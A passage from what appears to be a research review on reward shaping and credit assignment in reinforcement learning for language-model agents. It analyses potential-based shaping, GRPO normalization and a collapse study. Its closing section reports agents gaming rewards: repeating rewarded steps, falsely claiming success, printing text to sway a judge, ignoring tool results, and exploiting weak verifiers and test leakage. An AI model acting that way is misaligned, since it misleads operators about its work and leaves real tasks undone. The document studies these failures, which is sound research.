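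Because the labels rise at every step, the critic could also learn to treat a longer list of past actions as more progress. It might then reward an agent for repeating itself, especially since the researchers had removed long repetitions from its first training data. The results show no sign of this. About 33% of attempts got stuck in a loop after supervised training, about 25% after WebRL and about 21% after MiRA, although attempts that the agent ended wrongly became more common.

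### Rewarding a search for making the answer more likely

TIPS starts from a more direct measure of progress. The agent answers factual questions in up to four rounds of searching, and each turn consists of some reasoning, a search query and the results. After each turn, a second language model, the teacher, estimates how likely the correct answer has become. The potential is

Φ(S) = log[p(A₁ | S) + p(A₂ | S) + …],

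where S is the transcript so far, A₁, A₂ and so on are the accepted answers, and p is the probability that the teacher would write that answer next. The reward for turn k is

α[Φ(Sₖ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)].

If a search raises the teacher's probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.2, the potential rises by log 20, or about 3.0. An irrelevant search earns a reward near zero, and one that lowers that probability earns a negative reward. The agent never sees the correct answer during the attempt, but a potential may use information hidden from the agent.

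The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent's own model. In their main runs, Xie and colleagues replace it with a newer copy every 200 training steps. They don't need to train a separate progress model, and the scoring adds only about 12% to the computation. The scoring can still be wrong. In one attempt they show, a search earned a small negative reward even though its results contained the correct answer, *Watchmen*.

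### The proof and the last potential

Xie and colleagues use γ = 1, so the shaping reward needs no discount. From turn k to the last turn, K, the rewards add up to

α[Φ(S_K) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)].

The proof then sets Φ(S_K) to zero, which leaves −αΦ(Sₖ₋₁). This amount is fixed before turn k begins, so it can't change which action is best. Replacing the teacher between batches does no harm, because each attempt still uses one potential throughout.

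The proof is sound if the last potential is zero. Subtracting a constant from Φ can't guarantee this, because if one attempt ends at −0.2 and another at −3.9, no single constant brings both to zero. Xie and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that this method always works. The software has to overwrite the last potential with zero, which adds −αΦ to the last turn's reward.

Since the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, this reward is positive, and it is largest for the agent that found the least. Suppose two attempts at a question start with a probability of 0.01 for the correct answer. Useful searches raise it to 0.8 in one attempt, and poor searches raise it only to 0.02 in the other. The values in the table are multiples of α.

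| | Rewards for the searches | Closing payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful searches | 4.4 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Poor searches | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

With the final shaping reward, both attempts receive the same total, as the theorem requires. Without it, the first attempt receives 3.7α more than the second.

The pseudo-code in the appendix has no closing reward term. It scores the prompt, scores the transcript again after each turn, and subtracts each score from the next. If the training code does the same, these rewards add up to α log(p_end / p_start), where p_start and p_end are the teacher's first and last probability estimates. But the pseudo-code doesn't match the formula exactly, since it averages the log-probabilities of the accepted answers and the formula sums their probabilities. The training code may therefore include a step that the pseudo-code omits.

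Other passages make that seem less likely. Xie and colleagues also tried a variant that rewards a turn only when the potential reaches a new high. Their formula for the leftover in this variant includes the final score, and they argue that the leftover is harmless because it doesn't depend on the actions within a turn. But the final score does depend on those actions, since a better query now can lead to a higher score at the end. They also warn that a large α lets the shaping reward compete with the outcome reward. If training included the closing reward, the total shaping reward would be the same for every attempt at a question and could not favour one over another.

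### What an agent keeps if the potential stays open

Without the closing term, TIPS rewards the agent for ending with a transcript from which the teacher could give the correct answer. This is close to what the operator wants, because an agent with good evidence will usually answer correctly, and misleading evidence that makes a wrong answer more likely tends to lower the potential.

The logarithm can still distort the choice between strategies. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.001. A cautious strategy always raises it to 0.1, while a bold one raises it to 0.9 half the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the agent answers correctly as often as these probabilities suggest, the cautious strategy succeeds 10% of the time and the bold one about 45%. Yet the cautious strategy earns an average shaping reward of 4.6α and the bold one only 3.4α, because the logarithm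 gives more weight to gains at very low probabilities. The cautious strategy has the higher total return once α exceeds about 0.29. Xie and colleagues used weights between 0.05 and 0.3, so only weights at the top of their range would favor the cautious strategy in this example.

### How well TIPS worked

Using two sizes of Qwen2.5, the researchers compared TIPS with GRPO and PPO, a standard training algorithm that uses a critic. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer, averaged over seven sets of questions.

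| Training | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 28.54 | 30.86 |
| PPO, outcome reward only | 37.28 | 30.15 |
| PPO with rule-based turn rewards | 29.49 | 28.19 |
| TIPS | 41.71 | 33.60 |

The rule-based reward gave the 7-billion-parameter model a bonus for every search that ran without an error, and the model did worse than with no turn rewards. The smaller model also received a bonus when the search results contained an accepted answer, but it still did worse than with plain PPO.

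TIPS helped most on questions that required the agent to combine several facts. With the larger model, the score on one such set rose from 32.94 to 42.96 and on another from 8.94 to 17.05, while the score on ordinary trivia questions rose only from 63.71 to 64.31. Some of the average gain came from more stable training. GRPO's performance collapsed about two-thirds of the way through training and did not recover, and PPO drifted late in the run, so the final scores compare TIPS with agents that had performed better earlier in training.

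The choice of teacher mattered more than one might expect from the theorem. The 7-billion-parameter agent scored 41.7 with a copy of itself as the teacher, 30.0 with a differently trained Qwen model, and 29.0 with a Llama model. The last two scores were well below that of PPO without shaping. Xie and colleagues conclude that the teacher has to resemble the agent, since evidence that helps one model may not help another.

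If the closing term was present, all three teachers left the best policy unchanged, and the foreign teachers only made it harder to learn. If it was absent, the foreign teachers could also have made a different policy the best one. The scores are consistent with both explanations. A run with the last potential set to zero would distinguish them and require only a small code change.

### Using the probability itself

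A related method rewards the agent for increases in the probability instead of its logarithm. In *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) measure after each turn how likely the agent's own model is to write the correct answer, averaging over the answer's tokens so that long answers are not penalized. The reward for each turn except the last is the rise in this probability. The last turn, in which the agent answers, receives only the outcome reward, which scores the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

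Before the training algorithm rescales them, the turn rewards add up to

p(before answering) − p(at the start).

Here too the agent keeps what it has gained, but the leftover would now average about 0.10 for the cautious strategy and 0.45 for the bold one, which agrees with their success rates. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the leftover does little more than increase the weight of the outcome reward.

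Wang, Dai and colleagues tested each reward separately. The numbers are average word-overlap scores on seven sets of questions.

| Reward | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 51.9 | 32.3 |
| Information gain only | 52.8 | 34.4 |
| Both | 58.7 | 47.6 |

The agent did at least as well with the information-gain reward alone (second row) as with the outcome reward alone (first row). By contrast, BEACON's agent did far worse on household tasks with milestone rewards alone than with GRPO. Wang, Dai and colleagues infer that agents can't game the information gain. Seven sets of factual questions are too narrow a test for so general a claim, but the result suggests that an open potential is much less dangerous when the designer computes it from the correct answer.

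The smaller model benefited most from the combination, probably because it often failed every attempt at a question. When that happened, the attempts had equal outcome rewards but still differed in information gain.

Both methods need to know the correct answer during training, a limitation that Wang, Dai and colleagues acknowledge. A factual question has a few accepted answers that someone can list. No such list exists for the shop, because many different actions might get payments working. A designer could treat one known patch as the correct answer and reward the agent as that patch becomes more likely. The rollback is the better repair, but it would earn little or nothing because it doesn't make the patch more likely.

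### Step scores that replace the outcome

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, instead divide the outcome reward among the steps. They train a model to score each action, requiring only that the scores in an attempt add up to its outcome reward. A successful three-step attempt might get scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. During training, the agent receives these scores in place of the outcome reward.

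This is closely related to potential-based shaping. Let Φ be the sum of the scores so far, set to zero at the end of the episode. In the example, strict shaping with γ = 1 gives 0.2 on the first step, 0.5 on the second, and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 on the last, which is the outcome minus the accumulated potential. These rewards equal the step scores, so a perfect scoring model produces a safe shaping reward.

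The two methods differ when the model's estimates are wrong. Suppose the attempt above fails, but the model still gives the steps scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With strict shaping, the last step earns 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, so the total is zero, as it should be for a failure. With the step scores, the agent earns a total of 1 despite failing. It learns from the model's estimate of success, which the real outcome no longer corrects.

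Wang, Leong and colleagues also add an every-time bonus of 0.5 for each action that the environment can carry out. Without discounting, an agent that succeeds in 10 valid steps earns about 6, while one that wanders through 20 valid steps and fails earns about 10. Yet the agent did not visibly learn to wander. On ALFWorld, it succeeded on 79.1% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 77.6% without the bonus and 73.9% for PPO. The agent began training with expert demonstrations and already succeeded on 73.1% of the tasks, so it may have had little chance to discover that long failures earned more reward.

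The step scores seem to have carried useful information. When the researchers gave the agent random rewards instead, or divided the outcome reward equally among the steps, it did no better than with PPO.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues describe AgentPRM, a method from 2025, as scoring both an action's "promise", meaning the likelihood of success, and its "progress" from one step to the next. Only the progress score resembles a difference of potentials. Using the promise score as a reward would reward the agent at every step it stayed in a good position. Ten steps at a promise of 0.9 would earn 9 points, compared with 1 for finishing the task. Wang, Gooding and colleagues describe using the scores to guide a search among possible actions while the agent is working. In that use the agent doesn't accumulate the scores as reward, so it gains nothing by waiting in a promising state.

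## What the training algorithm does with shaped rewards

The theorem compares policies by their true expected returns, but training updates the policy using estimated advantages. Potential-based shaping does not change the true advantages, but it can change the estimates in ways that depend on the algorithm. Bahrpeyma therefore includes learned critics and reward normalization among the features of modern training under which the guarantee has to hold.

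### How a critic turns rewards into advantages

PPO and similar algorithms compare what happened with what a critic predicted. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead:

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is now the critic's prediction. If the reward plus the predicted return from the next state exceeds the earlier prediction, the action did better than expected. This estimate varies little between attempts, but it inherits the critic's errors. Another estimate, G − V(s), uses the rewards the agent actually received from this step to the end, with discounted sum G. It ranks actions correctly on average even if the critic is wrong, but it is noisy. Many implementations blend the two.

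Suppose the critic learns from the shaped reward and has become exact. It then predicts V(s) − Φ(s), and the one-step estimate is

[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Once the critic is accurate, every potential cancels at each step as well as on average, so shaping no longer affects training. Shaping can only help before then.

A fixed potential gives the same benefit as adding Φ(s) to the critic's output and training on the outcome reward alone. Let U be the critic's current output, however inaccurate. By the same algebra, the shaped estimate using U equals the unshaped estimate using U + Φ. The critic's training error is also the same in both cases, because the squared error between U(s) and the shaped return G − Φ(s) equals the squared error between U(s) + Φ(s) and G. This derivation is our own, but it is close to Wiewiora's result that shaping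 a table-based learner amounts to choosing its starting values.

In the shop example, Φ is the share of the checklist completed, γ = 1, and the final potential is zero. The agent has reproduced the bug and can either roll back the release, which ends the episode, or write a patch.

| Average one-step estimate, before subtracting the critic's value at the fork | Rollback | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Critic still predicts zero everywhere | 0.27 | 0.33 |
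| Critic is exact | 0.27 | −0.03 |

At first the patch looks better, because it earns 1/3 immediately and the untrained critic's value estimates don't account for the deduction at the end. Once training corrects those estimates, the rollback is ahead by 0.3, as it should be. Before then, a good potential would give the agent useful guidance.

TIPS, which rewards a search when it makes the correct answer more likely, uses G − V(s) with no one-step component. Xie and colleagues point out that, with a final potential of zero, shaping gives every token in a turn the same offset. The potential can therefore help only by making the baseline more accurate.

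Xie and colleagues also observe that returns shift for a while after they replace the teacher that supplies the potential. The true advantages haven't changed, but the critic still predicts returns under the old potential until it adjusts.

A critic doesn't neutralize other kinds of shaping rewards. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train agents for conversations in which they pursue a private goal while keeping the relationship intact. Each utterance receives 0.3 times a quality score, and the last one also receives the outcome reward. Even an exact critic subtracts only the agent's expected score, so utterances that score better than expected keep a positive advantage. This seems to have been useful here, since goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points over the untrained models.

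### A critic that knows only the outcome

MiRA rewards its web agent for rises in a progress score P, but its value critic V learns only from outcomes. The one-step estimate is therefore

[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] + α[P(s′) − P(s)].

V was never trained to predict the progress reward, so nothing cancels it. On average, each action's estimate is off by α times the change in progress that the action produces. This error can reverse the order of two actions, a consequence Wang, Gooding and colleagues don't draw. Suppose one action raises the chance of success by 0.05 and leaves the progress score unchanged, while another raises the progress score by 0.2 and leaves the chance of success unchanged. With γ = 1 and MiRA's α of 0.3, the first action's estimate rises by 0.05 and the second's by 0.06.

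MiRA's full formula mixes this estimate with one based on the whole return:

A = λ[r′ + γV(s′) − V(s)] + (1 − λ)[G − V(s)],

where r′ is the shaped reward, G is the sum of shaped rewards to the end, and λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the progress rewards in G add up to α[P(end) − P(s)]. The second action keeps its full 0.06 if its lead in progress lasts until the end. If the first action's attempt catches up, the second action gains nothing from G, and it wins only if λ is above 5/6.

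MiRA uses γ = 0.9, which makes the reversal easier. Suppose ten steps remain and the first action's attempt catches up in progress only at the last step. The one-step part then gives the first action 0.045 and the useless action 0.060, and the whole-return part gives them 0.019 and 0.037, so the useless action scores higher at every value of λ.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues intended the separate value critic as a safeguard, but it has the opposite effect in the one-step part because it leaves in the progress signal, most of which a critic trained on the shaped reward would have learned to cancel. Repairing the reward alone would not solve this, because even a strict difference of potentials, with the right discount and a final potential of zero, adds α[γP(s′) − P(s)] to the one-step estimate if the critic is trained only on the outcome.

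In one MiRA experiment, training used the one-step estimate alone. Success fell from about 31% before reinforcement learning to about 25% in the early phases, then recovered to just over 37%, compared with 43% for full MiRA. The MiRA paper attributes this result to the inaccurate value critic, which is plausible. But the uncancelled progress reward is also strongest in this variant, and the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

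### GRPO and a closed potential

GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R_i is the attempt's return. In the basic version, every action in the attempt receives this number.

All attempts in a group start from the same state, so with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping changes every return by the same amount, −αΦ(start). The mean changes by that amount too and the standard deviation stays the same, so shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. By this argument, which is again our own, a designer who follows the theorem exactly and trains with whole-attempt returns gets no benefit from the potential. If subgoal or progress rewards do change what this version of GRPO learns, they do so through any reward the agent keeps at the end of an attempt.

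Shaping that should have no effect can become harmful if a noisy judge scores the shared starting state separately for each attempt. The attempts then receive slightly different constants. When they all fail, their rewards differ only by this noise, which GRPO magnifies.

GRPO's group comparison also assigns credit less precisely than a critic in long episodes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that cuts its chance of success from 0.45 to 0.05, and then fails. A good critic's estimate drops to about 0.05 after the mistake, so the remaining actions get an average advantage of only −0.05. GRPO penalizes those actions as heavily as the mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues show that, before the division by the standard deviation, a group baseline adds variance in proportion to the squared gap between a state's value and the group average. They chose PPO for this reason.

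### When every attempt fails

If all attempts fail and the agent keeps its shaping rewards, each return is α times the attempt's share of completed subgoals. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels α, because the numerator and the denominator are both proportional to it. For example, if four failed attempts complete 0, 1/3, 2/3 and all of a checklist, their normalized returns are the same for any positive α.

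| α | Returns | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.01 | 0, 0.0033, 0.0067, 0.01 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

For comparison, if one of four attempts succeeds and there are no subgoal rewards, the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73. Completing the checklist in a group where every attempt fails therefore influences the model almost as much as a rare success does, whatever the weight on the subgoal rewards.

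This partial credit helps if the attempts that got further really were closer to success. In the shop example they weren't, and a small α no longer ensures that training favors the better route. Suppose the agent takes each route half the time, GRPO compares four attempts, and α is tiny. The table shows the rollback's average advantage; the patch's has the same size but the opposite sign. In the second row, both routes are ten times less likely to succeed than in the first.

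| Success rates (rollback, patch) | From groups with mixed outcomes | From groups where all fail or all succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3 | 0.243 | −0.099 | 0.144 |
| 0.06, 0.03 | 0.026 | −0.672 | −0.646 |

In the original shop, training still favours the rollback, but less strongly. On the harder task, most groups contain only failures, and the agent learns to write patches even though rollbacks succeed twice as often. Without the division, training would still favour the rollback on the harder task for any α below 0.045.

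### Why GRPO divides at all

The division is well justified when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) study how large a training step is safe for each question. The limit depends on curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the objective changes as the model's parameters change. They prove that, for a question the model solves with probability p, the curvature is at most proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore produces larger steps on questions where larger steps are safe.

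Their bound on the speed of learning is better with the division if the average standard deviation is below 0.4. A question solved 10% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.3. The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer and that learning one question doesn't interfere with learning another. In experiments on mathematics problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference to one with 7 billion.

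This argument holds only if the standard deviation reflects the chance of success. With a 0-or-1 reward, a group in which every attempt fails has no reward differences to magnify, so it produces no update. When the agent also receives shaping rewards, the standard deviation in such a group measures only the spread of those rewards, and the argument no longer applies.

### A reward for predicting the next observation

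Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested what happens to a small shaping reward under this division. The title refers to a puzzle about theories in which the brain tries to minimize surprise, namely why people don't retreat to a dark room where nothing surprising happens. Wang did 74 training runs, most of them on ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and registered predictions for the runs before they finished.

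At each step, the agent predicts a few features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it will see any objects. A program checks the prediction and gives it an accuracy Φ between 0 and 1. The agent then earns

α(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}),

with α = 0.1. It also earns 10 for completing the task and loses 0.1 for an invalid action.

Wang notes that the theorem doesn't cover the reward, although it looks like potential-based shaping, because Φ measures the accuracy of the agent's own predictions and so depends on the policy. The agent also keeps the last accuracy score when the episode ends. Over a whole episode, the reward adds up to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

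The small total gives little protection because the software applies GRPO to every step as a separate sample. It computes the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all attempts in the group, which is up to 200 numbers for four attempts of up to 50 steps. The largest possible advantage among n numbers is √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for four whole attempts but about 14 for 200 steps. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction in groups where every attempt had failed. Without division by the standard deviation, they were about 0.1.

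Scoring steps separately also undermines the cancellation. When the agent acts at step t, the earlier accuracy Φ_{t−1} is already fixed, so the agent scores best by choosing an action whose result it can predict. The next step's reward subtracts Φ_t, but that deduction counts only against the next action, because there is no critic to include it in the score of the action that earned the reward.

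Two propositions describe the all-fail groups. Under the first, α cancels out of the advantages when the prediction reward accounts for nearly all the spread in rewards. The advantages also don't depend on α when the penalty for invalid actions accounts for nearly all the spread, because the prediction reward is then negligible. Changing α matters only when the two contribute similar amounts. Under the second proposition, the prediction reward loses its influence once it is the same across the group, as it is when every prediction is correct.

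### The collapse

All eleven ALFWorld and WebShop runs that kept the reward and did not change GRPO's division ended with almost no successes. The table gives the results of a final test on 140 ALFWorld games.

| Model size | Success without the prediction reward | Success with it | First check at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9% | 0.0% | Step 30 |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 0.7% | Step 85 |
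| 8 billion | 45.0% | 0.0% | Step 65 |

At first, the two larger models did better with the reward than without it. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 40.6% at step 20 and began to decline around step 48. A developer who evaluated the method at step 20 would have seen an improvement.

Wang describes a feedback loop that starts when every attempt in a group fails and the agent learns only to be predictable. The agent then keeps to familiar places, so it succeeds less often and all-fail groups become more common. In the two runs where this was measured, the share of all-fail groups rose to 100% and stayed there. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It also made far fewer invalid actions and predicted its observations perfectly, so a developer who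 watched only those measures would have thought it was improving.

Reducing α didn't help. With α at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the success rate ended at 1% or less each time. Larger groups didn't help either. With 4, 8 and 16 attempts per group, the success rate reached zero at steps 85, 135 and 80.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The next table covers the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The figures are averages over the last six checks during training and differ somewhat from the final test results.

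| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No division and no prediction reward | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups left out of training | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward faded out early | 40.1% |
| Prediction reward faded out slowly | 0.0% |
| Random rewards with the same variance | 23.4% |
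| Reward only for increases in accuracy | 28.1% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, and did so again on WebShop. This is the strongest evidence for Wang's explanation, since nothing else about the training changed. But with the division removed, the prediction reward did not help. In the final test, the agent scored 52.9% with the reward and 57.9% without it.

Dividing by the spread causes the collapse only when the spread is measured within a group. GiGPO, a GRPO variant that adds comparisons between single steps but keeps this division, also ended at 0%. PPO did not collapse and reached 37.5% with the same reward. RLOO, which compares attempts without dividing, and REINFORCE++, which divides by the spread of the whole batch, also did not collapse. Both scored 4 to 7 points below their own baselines, which is within the noise of single runs.

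Removing the division prevented collapse only if it was done before the decline began. When Wang trained a collapsed agent for 50 more steps without the division, the agent failed every game at all 11 checks because it had no successes left to learn from. Wang also tested a rule that raises an alarm when the agent's choices have become less varied, its predictions are at least 95% accurate, and its episodes run nearly to the step limit. The rule gave warning of all three collapses on which it was tested, 13 to 73 training steps ahead, with one possible false alarm among eleven other runs.

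The agent didn't collapse under either reward in the last two rows of the table. Random rewards did serious damage, but the agent couldn't learn to control them. Rewarding only increases in accuracy violates the theorem more plainly than the original reward does, because the agent can collect it repeatedly, but it did less harm. Wang concludes that a frequent reward is dangerous if the agent can control it and if it keeps varying within groups while dominating the advantages. The reward for increases meets both conditions without causing a collapse, so the conditions don't fully predict one.

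Subgoal rewards can also meet both conditions, but the study didn't test them. Completing subgoals usually brings an agent closer to finishing a task, whereas a predictable agent has reason to avoid the actions that finish it. BEACON, which adds milestone scores to GRPO, improved success on the same household game. The study replicated the collapses well, but most of its comparisons between remedies rest on single runs, with one family of models and about a quarter of the usual training.

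### Teaching the prediction without rewarding it

Wang also tried removing the prediction from the reward. The agent still learned from the outcome through ordinary GRPO, but a separate update trained the model to write the correct prediction, as it would be trained on any other text. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised average success over three runs from 44.1% to 59.5%.

The gain doesn't seem to depend on the predictions being correct. When Wang trained the model on predictions shuffled between steps, it scored 81.4% and 67.9% in two runs. With random words instead, it scored 87.1% in a single run. Extra training on the same episodes without any such text gave 48.6%, so additional computation doesn't explain the gain either. Wang suggests that the additional update steadies training in some general way. If so, similar gains that researchers attribute to an agent understanding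 its environment better may have a different cause.

The method was less reliable elsewhere. On WebShop, practising the correct predictions gave 63.0% in one run and 46.0% in another, compared with 60.0% without this practice. With the 8-billion-parameter model, one run reached 85.0%, but two others collapsed to zero without any prediction reward. The model that practised shuffled predictions did not collapse, nor did one that practised the correct predictions at half the weight.

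## How an agent comes to pursue signs of progress instead of the end state

An agent can drift from what its operator wants because the shaping reward doesn't match the outcome reward, or because the outcome reward doesn't match the operator's end state. The theorem of Ng and colleagues solves only the first problem.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a proxy reward as unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) applies this definition to language-model agents. If the outcome reward is the true reward, strict potential-based shaping meets this condition because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. A checklist reward that the shop's agent keeps fails it, because with α = 1, switching from the rollback to the patch raises the shaped return but halves the chance of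 success.

Now suppose the outcome reward itself is faulty. The automated test purchase uses a dummy card, and a patch can get that card accepted without helping customers. After a patch, the test purchase succeeds 70% of the time, but real payments work only 30% of the time. After a rollback, both figures are 60%. The average outcome reward is therefore higher for the patch (0.7) than for the rollback (0.6). Strict shaping subtracts 1/3 from both, leaving about 0.37 and 0.27, so the patch still earns more and a better potential would only help the agent learn the wrong repair sooner.

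Neither kind of drift requires the agent to intend anything. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and signs of progress are usually easier to reach than success. At first, signs of progress and success tend to go together. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how further training then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare when developers built the evaluator, and how the scores for those outputs depend mostly on superficial features.

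### What the redirected agent does

The table lists five forms this can take and the fault in the reward behind each.

| Behaviour | Source of the undeserved reward | Where the gap lies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a rewarded step | The bonus is available again, with no deduction in between | Shaping and outcome |
| Waiting near completion | The agent earns reward for a high score at every step, as with the (1 − γ)Φ left by a missing discount | Shaping and outcome |
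| Finishing the checklist | The final potential is not zero, so the agent keeps αΦ(end) | Shaping and outcome |
| Stopping when the work looks done | The outcome judge accepts appearances, or a false claim of success costs nothing | Outcome and end state |
| Satisfying the judge | The judge approves a step or a result without the work behind it | Either |

An agent can produce signs of progress most easily by repeating rewarded steps. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers using search tools, and rewards tool use only when the final judgment is correct. Without that condition, the model searched too much. Yang and colleagues cite work that attributes much of the gaming of step scores to adding them up. Valuing a state by the lowest score still to come, instead of the sum, substantially reduced the gaming. This makes sense, because adding steps to raise the total no longer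 helps when only the minimum counts.

Stopping too early can be the best policy even when the outcome judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent has written a patch with a 0.3 chance of working. If it submits the patch as a finished repair, its expected reward is 0.3. If it reports that it could not fix the fault, it gets 0, so it should always claim success. For the operator, a false claim is worse than an honest report because it can leave payments down for hours while nobody is looking. If a false claim earned a reward of −1, the expected reward for submitting would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the honest report would be better. That penalty has to come from the outcome reward, because strict shaping can't change which ending is best.

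A judge that is easily fooled can distort either the shaping reward or the outcome reward, depending on what it judges. The Lean4AgenticRL agent that printed text to influence its stage judge was collecting shaping reward it had not earned. If the same judge had decided whether the software worked, the outcome reward would have been wrong. The judge can also be the agent itself. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* treats an agent's own verdict that it has finished as a hackable outcome reward.

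### Web agents that stop at the wrong place

MiRA, the web-agent method with the learned progress score, comes with an unusually detailed record of how its agents failed. Wang, Gooding and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort failed attempts by fixed rules. An attempt counted as "stuck midway" if the agent kept repeating an action or short sequence of actions, and as a "wrong termination" if the agent ended it with an incorrect result. Gemini correctly sorted all 20 hand-labelled examples of these two types.

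After MiRA, fewer attempts got stuck than after supervised training, but wrong terminations rose to about 31%. One could read this as an agent that learned to complete subgoals and then stop. The researchers offer two other explanations. Training rewards successful endings, so agents become inclined to end an attempt even when they aren't confident. And the judge often checks only whether the agent reached the right page, without verifying the details of its answer. (The judge does receive the history of actions, but it can still base its verdict on the last page.)

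In both explanations, the outcome reward causes the problem. The researchers also saw the rise in all the trained agents, including those that had no subgoal rewards. MiRA's discount factor of 0.9 probably adds to the pressure to skip checking, because an agent with a 0.50 chance of being right gains from one more step of checking only if that step raises the chance above 0.56.

The progress reward could still contribute to wrong terminations, because a MiRA agent that stops wrongly keeps the reward for its last progress score. Measuring this contribution would require comparing wrong terminations with and without the progress critic, but the published ablation compares success rates.

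In another test, Wang, Gooding and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of subgoals and had it check its own progress at each step, without any training or bonus. Stuck attempts fell from 48.41% to 39.87%, but wrong terminations rose from 9.52% to 12.03%. Wrong terminations can therefore rise even without a bonus.

The rise is small and could easily be chance, since the percentages match 12 wrong terminations in 126 attempts and 19 in 158. It also disappears among attempts that the agent ended itself. If every success was such an attempt, about 28% of these endings were wrong without the subgoal list and about 27% with it. The agent prompted with the list ended a larger share of its attempts itself. The same calculation for the trained MiRA agent gives about 42%, but that agent uses a smaller model, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the progress reward.

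Wang, Gooding and colleagues consider wrong endings preferable to loops, since the agent at least gets through the website. That's reasonable for a developer deciding what to improve next. But an operator might prefer the loop, because an agent that runs out of steps has visibly failed, whereas a report with the wrong delivery date looks just like a correct one.

### Searching without using the results

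*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies research agents that earn high reward with correctly formatted tool calls and correct answers, even though their reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The paper calls this "tool-call hacking".

Their main example is DeepResearcher, an existing search agent, which they retrained with a larger set of information sources. Its reward combined scores for correct formatting and the final answer. After training, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser, which opens and reads pages. This preference might just be efficient, but the agent also did slightly worse than the original version with fewer sources, scoring 61.7% compared with 64.3% on one set of questions.

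In a second, more informative test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". The agent often wrote that it had found the information and carried on. They describe this as a consistent pattern, but they give one example and don't say how often it happened.

This agent had no subgoal or progress reward. The formatting score might encourage needless calls, but it can't explain why the agent ignored the results. The agent more likely ignored them because the answer score doesn't depend on how it reached the answer. A model that already remembers a fact can search, ignore the results, and still get full reward.

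### Reward hacking without any shaping

The clearest evidence that a faulty outcome check alone is enough to cause this behavior comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). They gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak check accepts any answer that labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A strict check renames the trains first, so a list of names fails but a general rule still passes.

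The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, rewarding one with a weak check and the other with a strict check. With the weak check, a gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the strict check it stayed near zero. Shaping can't have caused the gap, because there were no intermediate rewards. However, the models were trained on puzzles with a single answer, not long tasks.

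Weak checks are common in the tasks that developers generate for agents. For *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) built thousands of command-line tasks and asked a strong model to inspect them. The model judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% gave away the answer in the starting files. The researchers then repaired the tasks. An agent trained on the repaired tasks with only outcome rewards scored 65.6% on one benchmark, compared with 59.8% when trained on the unrepaired tasks. On a harder benchmark, the score rose from 27.3% to 29.6%, which is within the margin of error. The inspection also looked for ambiguous and contradictory instructions, so some of the gain may have come from clearer instructions.

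Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often finished models take shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds a prediction model and can see its score on a public test set. In one task, the same people or devices appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. This raises the public score but fails on hidden data. Across seven agents, 57.1% of runs exploited a shortcut. Explicitly warning agents against such shortcuts reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

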